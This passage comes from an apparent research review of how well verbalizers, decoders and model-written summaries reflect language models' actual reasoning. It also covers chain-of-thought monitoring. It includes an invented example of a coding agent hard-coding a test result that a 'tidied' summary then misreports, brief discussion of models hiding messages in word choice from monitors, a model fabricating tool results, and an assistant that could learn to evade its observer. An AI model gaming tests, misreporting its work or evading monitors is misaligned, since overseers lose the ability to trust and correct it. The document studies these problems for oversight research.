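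The results in the table fit this explanation. It is easier to invent reasoning that leads to a right answer than to a wrong one, and the descriptions contained far more reasoning when the answer was right. Even among descriptions that clearly predicted Gemma's answer, across the full set of problems, 27% gave reasonably coherent reasoning when the answer was right, compared with one out of 26 when it was wrong. However, the same pattern would appear if Gemma really did solve the easy problems step by step and guessed at the others.

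Stronger evidence comes from deliberately invented descriptions. Hu and Greenblatt gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the problems and some examples of real descriptions, and had it write fake ones without seeing any activations. A single fake usually led to a worse reconstruction than the real description, but the best of ten was about as good. Picking the best of ten requires the real activation, which gives the fakes a small advantage. Even so, the reconstruction scores are not evidence that the real descriptions contain more than a clever guesser could supply.

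The NLAs also tracked the numbers poorly. One problem was to work out how many 24-cent cans of soup a dollar will buy. Gemma's NLA described it as a question about candies and about dividing a dollar by 25 cents. The researchers then varied the price and compared the activations. For all three NLAs, the FVE was negative, meaning the rebuilt activations were further from the real ones than the average activation was. Gemma's NLA picked up some of the change in price, while Qwen's seemed to miss it entirely.

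Across different problems, only Qwen's NLA did worse than the average activation. Much of its error was the same shift on every problem. After the researchers corrected for it, more than three-quarters of the NLA's reconstructions beat the average, so the NLA distinguished between problems, though apparently not between prices.

Hu and Greenblatt saw invented reasoning more clearly in an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B. When they gave the oracle activations from the text of the problem, it wrote convincing solutions that led to the correct answer. It did so just as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong, so the oracle must have been solving the problems itself.

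They then withheld those activations, had Qwen fill its reasoning with the letter "x" before answering, and gave the oracle only the activations from that filler. Some of the oracle's answers looked excellent. For a problem about handcuffing an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, it described pairing eight people into four couples and gave the right formula, 8!/(2⁴ × 4!) = 105. In another problem, Qwen had to divide 128 students into teams of at most eight, and correctly answered 16. The oracle described dividing 32 people into groups of eight and getting 4. This was the wrong problem, but the fluent description fooled the graders, who gave it the top mark for coherence.

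An NLA's verbalizer might do the same thing less visibly. Its descriptions usually restate the problem badly, so values such as 14/7 may come from the activation rather than from the verbalizer's own arithmetic. But the verbalizer has limited space and need not write down everything it has recovered.

### What would rule out invention

Hu and Greenblatt suggest counting how many invented descriptions it takes before one reconstructs the activation as well as the real description does. A very large number would mean that the real description contains something hard to guess from the problem. Researchers would also have to paraphrase the descriptions, in case the real one did better because its wording carried a private code.

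Steering could provide better evidence if the description predicted a particular wrong answer. In the slope problem, a researcher could change only the 14/7 in the description to 21/7. If Gemma then answered 3, and vectors from other problems hardly ever made it answer 3, the intermediate value very likely affected the answer. Correcting an answer is a less specific test, because a model that is close to the right answer may reach it after any disturbance.

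Researchers could also test a verbalizer on problems with two equally natural solutions. They could train two copies of a model to use different methods and give both the same problem. A verbalizer that invents its steps from the problem and the answer would describe the same method for both copies.

A judge's opinion that a method is plausible doesn't show that the model used it. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B and counted a description as successful if it named a technique that was plausible given the problem and Qwen's answer. An invented technique could meet this standard, so their scores don't show how often Qwen used the technique described, though they are useful for comparing stages of training.

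### Models built to reason in vectors

The models in these tests had learned to reason in words, and the researchers stopped them from doing so. Other models learn to reason without words from the start of their reasoning training, mainly because written reasoning can run to thousands of tokens and takes a lot of compute to produce.

An ordinary model converts its last-layer activation into a word and then reads that word as its next input. A *latent reasoning model* skips the word and takes the activation itself as the next input. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) writes the process as:

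x → z₁ → z₂ → … → z_L → a

Here x is the prompt, each z is a vector and a is the answer. The vectors have no inherent meaning in words, so people need a translation to follow the reasoning.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studies two designs. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its steps and replaces those steps with vectors one at a time during training. CODI trains a model to reason in words and in vectors side by side, and pushes a key activation in the vector reasoning to match the one in the word reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used each design to train GPT-2 small and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, with six vectors for each problem.

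Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the models needed the vectors. When they removed all six on two sets of logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer. Earlier researchers had taken Coconut's success on such puzzles as a sign that it searched many paths at once in its vectors. A translation of that search would have described something the answer didn't depend on. The models did need at least some of the vectors for arithmetic, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to decode those.

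### Finding the sums in the vectors

Their decoder is much simpler than a verbalizer. It applies the model's output layer to each vector and lists the ten tokens the vector most resembles. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The correct steps for finding her total time are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In the version of Coconut built on GPT-2, the top tokens at three successive points in the reasoning were 30, 40 and 70.

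A program then searched the lists for a complete correct solution in which every number appeared before the result that depended on it. For problems this model answered correctly, the program found the reference solution 54% of the time. The rate rose to 65% when other valid solutions counted, and to 93% when the program could also take numbers from the question. The other three models reached 65% to 71% with numbers from the question but only 8% to 17% without them, because their vectors mostly contained results rather than the numbers used to calculate those results.

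A search through dozens of numbers might find a solution by luck. To check this, the researchers searched for solutions to unrelated problems. They found at least one out of five only 2% to 8% of the time, so luck explains little of the result.

This search requires a known solution. For cases without one, Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a second method:

1. Take the top whole number from a vector as the result of a step.
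2. List the sums that could produce it from earlier results, numbers in the previous vector or numbers in the question.
3. Change one of the numbers in the question that the step depends on, and run the model again.
4. Keep the step if the vector's top number changes to the new expected result.
5. Work backwards from the answer and join the steps that passed.

For example, if Carmen solved 6 crosswords instead of 3, the 30 should become 60. Each step got three such checks. When Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, the method found a full solution 93% of the time if each step had to pass at least one check, and 67% if each had to pass all three. Success was up to 62 percentage points lower when the model's answer was wrong. The method also worked much worse for Coconut on the larger Llama model.

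These checks guard well against invented steps. A verbalizer could guess the problem and make up "10 × 3 = 30", but this decoder has no language model that could do so, and the number has to change when the problem does. The checks show that a vector represents 30, and that it represents 60 when the problem changes, but they don't show that the model uses the number to reach its answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also warn that the vectors may be readable only because both designs learned from written solutions. A model that developed its own way of reasoning in vectors might not represent whole numbers in them.

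### Readable vectors that the model can do without

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such patterns come from the vector reasoning. One control used the same training stages as Coconut but replaced the vectors with fixed learned tokens, so the model could not feed its activations back in as inputs. This model's activations at those tokens still matched intermediate results more often than CODI's did. Another control was a version of Coconut that sometimes went through the training stages out of order.

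The researchers then removed the vectors (or, in the first control, the tokens) and measured accuracy on arithmetic. All the models were built on GPT-2 small.

| Model | Accuracy with vectors or tokens | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, stages out of order | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Fixed tokens | 26.4% | 21.4% |

The version of Coconut trained out of order did better without its vectors, even though they had shown a similar pattern of readable results. A correct translation of the vectors would have made them look useful when they were making the model perform worse.

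Removing a vector can still mislead, since a model may have a second way to reach the answer that it uses only when the first is missing. Aswal and colleagues therefore also ran the models on one problem and inserted the vectors from another. For both versions of Coconut and for CODI, inserting all the vectors at once shifted the output strongly towards the other problem's answer. This shows that the vectors affect the arithmetic, even in the model that performs better without them. The researchers conclude that people should treat the vectors as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation", and should test what they do before trying to read them.

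### Decoders that write out the reasoning

More recent systems train a decoder to turn the vectors into full sentences, so the decoder may again invent details. The decoder in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) reproduces the mathematical logic of its examples but sometimes writes "Ethan" for "Eliza" or "miles" for "meters". The paper dismisses these errors as trivial. They don't affect the arithmetic, but they resemble the false details in NLA descriptions and show that the decoder fills gaps with likely words, which means it could also fill in a missing step this way.

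*RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation system that compresses its reasoning into special tokens, which a second model explains in plain language. The second model also sees the user's profile, click history and final recommendation, so it could write a sensible explanation without reading the special tokens. Swapping in another user's tokens would show how much the explanation depends on them.

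*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes a better check. Its decoder recovered every intermediate result in the right order on about half of the questions, more than for any comparison system. The researchers then made pairs of problems that differed in one intermediate value, and the decoded reasoning usually contained the new value. The model's answer also followed the decoded reasoning far more often than in the other systems. A decoder that ignored the vectors and wrote standard solutions would not match the model's answer when the model made a mistake, because its text would lead to the right answer.

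Sometimes the correct translation may be that there is nothing to report. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) studied a chess model that reasons in vectors and found that replacing the vectors had almost no effect on whether the model played legal moves. The researchers also used a tool that estimates which words an activation makes the model likely to write. They first confirmed that the tool could recover real content from the model's written chess reasoning, then applied it to the vectors and found nothing comparable. A decoder trained to write chess commentary would probably produce some for these vectors anyway, so this model would be a useful test of whether a decoder can refrain from producing commentary when there is nothing to translate.

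## Model-written summaries of another model's written reasoning

When a model reasons in readable text, anyone who has both the reasoning and a summary of it can compare them. Users of the leading commercial models usually can't, because the companies hide the reasoning and show them a summary or nothing at all.

### What users are shown

Anthropic's models never return their raw chain of thought, whatever setting a developer chooses. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current guide for developers, a different model writes a summary, which isn't shown to the reasoning model. Anthropic says the purpose is "preventing misuse". It also says that a summary "preserves the key ideas", but gives no figures to support this. On newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, users get the summary only if the developer requests it.

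Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but Claude 4 returned summaries instead, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. AWS's *Extended thinking* also warns that the summariser's instructions may change. Summaries could therefore become more or less reliable without any change to the reasoning model.

OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning but lets developers request a summary. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5, refers to "summarizers" that differ between models and makes no claim about their accuracy. In its example, where a user asks for the capital of France, the summary describes the model considering whether to add "just a hint of that charm" for which Paris is known. The answer is a single plain sentence. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model considered this or the summariser made it up. Google describes its thought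 summaries as "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts".

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) gives two reasons for hiding a model's reasoning: competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. A summary meant to avoid these risks may have to omit things deliberately, which makes it a poor substitute for the original reasoning in an audit.

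Some summaries are missing. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* confirmed that o3 sometimes returned no summary, particularly when it had access to tools. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on 22 human rights cases but did not score their summaries, because the summaries were often empty and "possibly unfaithful".

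### A faithful summary and a tidied one

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that a summary may leave out hedging, abandoned attempts and self-corrections. It may also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was or add claims with no basis in it. They did not test summaries themselves, but an invented example shows what they have in mind. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a function that calculates postage, and writes:

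> The test expects 14.50 for a 3 kg parcel, but the function returns 13.00. Maybe there is a 1.50 surcharge above 2 kg. Adding it fixes this test but breaks the 5 kg one. I can't find where the 1.50 comes from. I'll return 14.50 whenever the weight is exactly 3. All tests pass now. Other weights may still be wrong.

A faithful summary might be:

> The model tried a surcharge for parcels over 2 kg, but this broke another test. The model could not explain the missing 1.50, so it hard-coded the expected price for 3 kg. All tests pass, but according to its reasoning, prices for other weights may be wrong.

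A tidied one might be:

> The model found that the function left out a 1.50 surcharge for heavier parcels. It corrected the calculation, and all tests pass.

The tidied summary drops the failed attempt, the doubt and the shortcut. It also presents the surcharge as the explanation for the error, although the model had abandoned that idea. A code reviewer would probably approve the code after reading this summary but reject it after reading the other one.

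*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) scores summaries in a way that would catch this. It measures what share of the items in the reasoning a summary keeps, and how often the summary includes items that are absent from the reasoning or contradict it. After its opening sentence, the agent's reasoning makes six points: the surcharge attempt, the broken test, the unexplained 1.50, the hard-coded price, the passing tests and the doubt about other weights. The tidied summary keeps one of these points, and two of the summary's three claims are wrong.

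But these scores weight every item equally. A summary could include five of the six points and contain no false claims, yet leave out the hard-coded price, which is what a reviewer needs to know.

### Comparing real summaries with the reasoning

Few published studies compare summaries with the reasoning they summarize. The most direct comparison is in an appendix to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026). The comparison covers summaries and reconstructions of the hidden reasoning for 18 answers by Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 by GPT-5.6 Sol, all to problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. It includes only reconstructions within 5% of the length the company reported, although a reconstruction of the right length can still contain wrong words. In a separate set of programming problems, Claude models' hidden reasoning was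 about five times as long as the summaries.

In nine of the 18 Opus answers, the reasoning stated the result before deriving it, and the summaries mostly showed this. In one geometry problem, the reasoning and the summary both opened with the answer, 293. The reasoning continued with "Let me verify by computing", but the summary continued with "Let me set up coordinates". The same calculation followed in both, so the new wording made a check look like the source of the answer.

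Another summary left out Opus's uncertainty. Opus half-remembered a value for the area of a triangle, put a question mark after it, then abandoned it and calculated 507√3. The summary stated the half-remembered value as fact and gave the calculated one two sentences later, so a reader would see two different areas with no sign that Opus had only guessed the first.

The worst case came from GPT-5.6 Sol, on a problem about pairing twelve letters at random. In its reasoning, the model counted 1,920 favourable pairings out of 10,395, simplified the fraction to 128/693 and ended with a few notes on how to present the answer. The summary covered only those notes and contained no mathematics. It also described the user's request for a step-by-step answer as "a great way to clarify things", an opinion absent from the reasoning that Panfilov and colleagues print. The remark about the charm of Paris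 in OpenAI's example is similar.

Panfilov and colleagues think these errors are what one would expect if a weaker model summarises a stronger one. Their sample is too small to estimate an error rate. It also contains only mathematics problems, and the models committed no misconduct on them. The errors are mostly harmless there, but omitting a doubt or a shortcut from a summary would matter much more in an audit.

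No published experiment seems to have measured how much less a monitor catches when it reads a summary instead of the raw reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitors do far worse when they see only a model's actions and outputs than when they read its reasoning. Monitors that read a summary would presumably perform somewhere in between. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites work by Algaba and colleagues in which readers used summaries or full reasoning to predict whether an answer was correct. How much each helped depended heavily on whether the reader could see the prompt and how capable the reader was, so a single figure for the loss might not mean much.

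In a small user study, *ReTrace* (2025) compared raw reasoning with two diagrams of its structure. People judged answers correctly 17 times out of 18 with the raw text, and 16 and 17 times out of 18 with the diagrams. The questions were easy, so there was little room for improvement. One participant missed in the raw text that part of the reasoning was a check, but noticed it in the diagrams. A good reorganisation can therefore show what the summary of the geometry problem obscured.

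A company could easily run the missing experiment, since it holds both the raw reasoning and the summary. Davies and Bearman already recommend that developers report how well monitors do with actions only, with reasoning only and with everything. Adding the summary as another condition would measure how much worse monitors do when they see it instead of the raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman also want developers to give qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning. Several developers have already shared theirs with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for a pilot risk assessment.

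### Raw reasoning that is hard to read

Even with access to the raw text, readers would find some of it hard to follow. A comment quoted alongside the essay *The unintelligibility is ours* gives the example "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", a phrase o3 learned to write. The commenter doubts that this is an efficient shorthand, since a shorthand would not repeat a word, and suspects that o3's style drifted because nothing in training kept it close to ordinary English. If that is right, a translator that turned the phrase into a sensible thought would be inventing its meaning.

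Panfilov and colleagues report that compressed, alien-looking reasoning is widespread in GPT models, though they don't give a rate. While designing a web page, GPT-5.5 wrote "Need app.css truncated. Need maybe not need." A programmer can follow much of the surrounding text, which names the components the model plans to build. But a summariser has to turn the fragments into sentences, and it could easily present "maybe not need" as a firm decision.

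The best-known measurement of illegible reasoning turned out to be unreliable. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose had DeepSeek's open model R1 answer 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scored how illegible the reasoning was. R1 produced a lot of gibberish. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code but ran R1 on another company's servers.

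| Company running R1 | Average illegibility | Scores of 7 or more | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's data) | 4.31 | 20.3% | 36.6% |
| Novita (repeat) | 2.28 | 0% | 40.5% |

Nothing in the repeat scored above 5 for illegibility, and nostalgebraist found none of it illegible in any meaningful sense. Jose's paper puts the share scoring 7 or more at 29.4%, but nostalgebraist could not reproduce that figure from the stored data. Of the 60 most illegible responses in the original data, 42 led to wrong answers. Targon had probably set the model up badly. Jose has accepted that this undermines some of the paper's conclusions, but still thinks that models may get some use out of text that people can't read. It makes sense to check that a model is running properly before translating its strange reasoning.

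In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models and tested whether incomplete versions helped weaker models finish the task. Reasoning from the best-performing and the most efficient models helped least. This is a concern if a cheap, weaker model has to write the summaries, although finishing a task is harder than summarising someone else's work on it.

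Davies and Bearman propose that developers report legibility on a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), using a language model grader calibrated against human ratings. The scale measures whether a person could follow the reasoning without help, so text that needs a translator would score low however good the translation was. Google DeepMind already reports something close to this and describes the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon as "legible". In a report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI instead prints "plain-language interpretations" next to the original reasoning, so readers can at least see where an interpretation goes beyond the text.

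### Two layers of error

Even a perfect summary can't correct written reasoning that misreports the model's computation. In a made-up example, a hint in the prompt changes a model's answer, and the model mentions the hint in its reasoning 60% of the time. If summaries keep 90% of those mentions, a reader learns about the hint in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of cases. Perfect summaries would raise this only to 60%. Similarly, NLAs detected suspicions of being tested in Claude in cases where its written reasoning never mentioned them, so a summary of that reasoning couldn't have included them.

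Davies and Bearman describe several ways in which written reasoning can mislead. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, even though the words have little to do with that computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words, like the private codes researchers looked for in NLAs. Summarising would make this last problem worse, because a summary keeps the innocent surface meaning and loses the exact wording that carried the message.

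Reading a model's written reasoning is usually not enough to check whether it reflects the model's computation. Li, Ma and colleagues studied DeepSeek-14B, an open reasoning model, as it looked for security flaws in code. They trained a probe to detect whether the model's reasoning identified a flaw, then removed the corresponding direction from its activations while it worked. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions. This is modest evidence that the written step reflected something the model used, and a summary of the reasoning could not have provided it.

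Their study also shows that a reader can misjudge reasoning even with the complete text. Three OpenAI models judged security analyses by DeepSeek-14B and two larger models. The judges had the code, the raw reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer, yet they labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. All three accepted an analysis that two human experts rejected, which blamed a flaw on a misunderstanding of how the programming language C marks the end of a string.

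The geometry problem contains both layers of error. Restoring "Let me verify by computing" would correct the summary and show readers that Opus had its answer before it wrote out the calculation, but they still wouldn't know where 293 came from. Panfilov and colleagues think Opus recalled it, which is plausible for a published competition problem, but Opus might instead have worked it out in its activations before writing anything down.

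## Whether descriptions help predict what a model will do

If a description correctly explains why a model did something, it should help a reader predict what the model would do without that cause. For example, if a verbalizer attributes a wrong answer to a misleading hint in the prompt, removing the hint should usually change the answer. Researchers can test this by removing the hint, even if they don't know the model's true reasoning.

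### Finding causes in real conversations

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a large test of this kind built from odd things that models do in ordinary use. In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B explained a script with a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". The call randomNum(10, 2) gives whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", so the original names seem to have caused the error.

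CHIVE finds such cases automatically:

1. The target model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses, and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it.
3. An agent, also built on Opus 4.6, tries about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. The target answers each edited prompt 30 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 uses the question to count how often the behaviour still occurs.
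4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep the best-supported cases.

Each case yields up to four claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because the agent had picked those edits as worth testing. The researchers removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or results that did not recur, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

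### Three tools and no improvement

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and a claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the baseline condition, it has no tools. In each of the other conditions, it can make up to five calls to one tool. With the first tool, it can query an activation oracle about a stretch of the conversation. With the other two, it picks up to 32 tokens per call and gets either an NLA description of each token or the labels of each token's 15 most active SAE features. It can't edit the prompt or steer the target model, because that would come close to running the experiment it is supposed to predict.

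The table shows the AUC for the claims about Gemma, where guessing would give 0.5.

| What the predictor has | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini significantly worse. Opus's drop with the NLA is 0.006 in one of the paper's tables and 0.012 in another, but both are within the noise. The tools also didn't help on Qwen3-8B, on all 4,433 claims about Gemma before filtering, or with different numbers of calls and tokens. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

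One possible explanation is that the predictor ignored the tools. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, where language models asked to predict a text classifier's output mostly seemed to classify the text themselves. One explanation method described the class "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" and another with "Dentistry, teeth", yet both got the same average score on a set of medical professions.

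Opus did use the tools, however, and they changed its yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of claims, mostly towards predicting that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, an overall loss of about two points.

### A topic without a cause

The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. Among 479 claims where the edit did change Gemma's behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement of the cause for only three. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Adding these clues to the baseline prediction raised its AUC by 0.001, so they mostly repeated information already available to Opus in the conversation.

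In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, the predictor had leaned slightly towards the right answer. The descriptions may have been true of what Gemma represented, but they led the predictor to the wrong cause.

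The tools helped in some cases. In one, Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that cannot generate text, for a chatbot. The predictor had to judge whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt specified that the chatbot must reply in natural language. Nothing in the NLA's descriptions suggested that Gemma was distinguishing between models that can generate text and models that can't, and the predictor correctly inferred that the recommendation would stay the same.

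An activation reflects what a model computes for one prompt, but the model's response to a different prompt also depends on its weights. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may therefore contain too little information to show causes, or that they contain the information but the tools fail to extract it. The same kinds of tools do help in auditing games, probably because fine-tuning adds something unusual to the activations, such as a secret word that isn't in the prompt. But in CHIVE, the cause is usually already in the prompt.

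Nobody knows how many of these effects can be predicted without running the experiment, so the best possible score on the test is unknown. The test also doesn't measure how well a tool helps researchers think of new causes, which is the use Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend for NLAs. To examine that use, Karvonen and colleagues described the four behaviours from the NLA paper, including the Russian replies and the miscalculating tool, to two older Claude models that could not have seen the paper in training. For each behaviour, the cause found with the NLA was among the model's first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, the result suggests that choosing between possible causes is often harder than thinking of them.

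### What Qwen learns from its own descriptions

In other tests, a reader did learn more from NLA descriptions than from the text. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B identify a blogger's age group and the period in which a book was written, as well as an essayist's native language. Qwen got either the text or NLA descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random points in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question.

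Qwen therefore seems to pick up clues about writers that it doesn't use when asked about them. The verbalizer, which began as a copy of Qwen, might also have drawn some of the conclusions itself. Either way, a stronger reader may not need the help, because Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both had only the text. CHIVE's predictors were also strong readers, which may partly explain why the tools added nothing there.

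Bazzani and Mossing's test of whether a misleading mark caused a wrong answer used 438 cases in which Qwen answered correctly once the mark was removed and 438 in which it made the same mistake anyway. The judge also saw 48 labelled descriptions from other cases, from which it could have learned any consistent sign of the mark's influence, but longer training still did not improve the scores. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar set-up to ask whether the marks were on the right answers, which depends only on the text, while Bazzani and Mossing's question depends on what Qwen would have done without the mark.

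In a third test, on invented facts, the researchers gave Qwen 62 clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken, and kept those where it reliably made up a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of activations from the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records". The judge flagged honest transcripts only about 1% of the time, but results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare NLAs.

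All of the scores that they tracked during training rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that they diverged, although reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing offer three possible explanations:

| Score after the first 100 steps | Information tested | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Did not improve | Influence of the mark, blogger's age | The activation contains little of this information |
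| Fell | Period of a book, method for a mathematics problem | The activation contains it, but mentioning it does little for reconstruction |
| Kept rising for most of training | Secret word, concept added by steering | Mentioning it helps reconstruction, but the verbalizer is still learning to report it |

The right remedy depends on which explanation is true. More training could help with secret words, while identifying a book's period calls for a different reward or for stopping training earlier. If the activation doesn't contain the information, no change to the reward will help. These explanations are inferences from the shape of the training curves, and a probe could test them. For example, if a probe could tell from the activations which mistakes the mark had caused, missing information would not explain the result on that test.

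### Whether a model explains itself better

A model that explains its own behaviour may have *privileged access*, meaning it can learn about its own computation in a way an outside observer can't. It also doesn't have to work from a few copied activations.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested ordinary written explanations from 18 models. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer, for example. Other models then predicted its answer for a real patient who differed in one or two respects. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

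gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it eliminates 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The models' average gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so their explanations carried useful information. But for 5% to 15% of predictions, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

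Most of this benefit did not require privileged access to the model's reasoning. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For Claude 4.5 models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with other models', or about nine-tenths as much. Because an unrelated model's plausible explanation helps nearly as much, a good score on this test is weak evidence that an explanation describes the model's actual reasoning.

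Training may increase a model's advantage in predicting its own behavior. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen. The models then predicted whether and how removing a hint would change Qwen's answer. Qwen was right 83% of the time, compared with 58% for Llama. Qwen may have had an easier task, because it could answer the question again without using the hint, while Llama had to guess what Qwen would say.

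A model's advantage in describing its own activations seems to come from the similarity between the describing model and the one described. In one test, descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B's activations were scored on how well they predicted activity on text. Llama 3.1 8B's own descriptions scored 0.50, and those from the older Llama 3 8B scored 0.49, while those from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored at most 0.34. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that such results follow from the architecture and are not evidence of introspection, because a model can already process activations in its own format, while a different model must first learn to convert them.

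Karvonen and colleagues found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves on CHIVE's more varied claims. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's, using 23,944 examples each time. Each model predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself. Training made models much better at this task, but only about as good as Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation. When the researchers trained models to write full explanations instead, those explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

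### An observer inside the model

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports better results from giving a model a separate role for answering questions about itself. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to act as an *observer* of its usual role as an assistant. The observer has the same weights as the assistant and processes the whole conversation, but training rewards it for accuracy instead of for being a good assistant. In half of the 49,900 initial training examples, the question was about what the assistant would do next, and in the other half it was about a response the assistant had written under a hidden instruction, such as to adopt a certain persona.

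The researchers then tested the observer on sycophancy, lies, cheating on programming tasks and similar behaviour. In a separate test, it saw only the user's prompt and answered multiple-choice questions about the assistant's next response.

| Method | Average AUC on five oversight tests | Next-response questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 | 63% |
| Assistant trained for honesty | 0.864 | – |
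| GLM-5.3, a larger model, reading the transcript | 0.828 | 48% |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 | 71% |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 | 58% |
| Other models given the observer's training | 0.647 and 0.684 | 43% |

The activation oracle's 71% shows that descriptions of activations can help predict behaviour. The test suited the oracle, though, because its training had included predicting responses. The oracle also had to predict only what the model was about to do, which the model's activations may already represent. CHIVE instead requires predicting what the model would do after a change to the prompt.

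The researchers take the other models' poor scores as evidence that the observer benefits from privileged access. The comparison is weak, because those models also did much worse than GLM-5.3, which had neither that training nor access to Qwen's weights. The training may have suited those models badly. The observer's lead over GLM-5.3 also disappeared when both reasoned before answering (0.823 against 0.822), although the researchers suspect that having to state a probability in words lowered the observer's score.

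The oversight tests had fixed answers such as "yes" and "no", and the researchers did not measure whether the observer's free-form explanations were accurate. Training the observer unexpectedly improved other methods. Asking the retrained assistant directly gave an average AUC of 0.892, up from 0.776, and the activation oracle also improved. Because training one role affected the other, the researchers worry that a misaligned assistant could also corrupt its observer. They advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, which could teach it to evade the observer.
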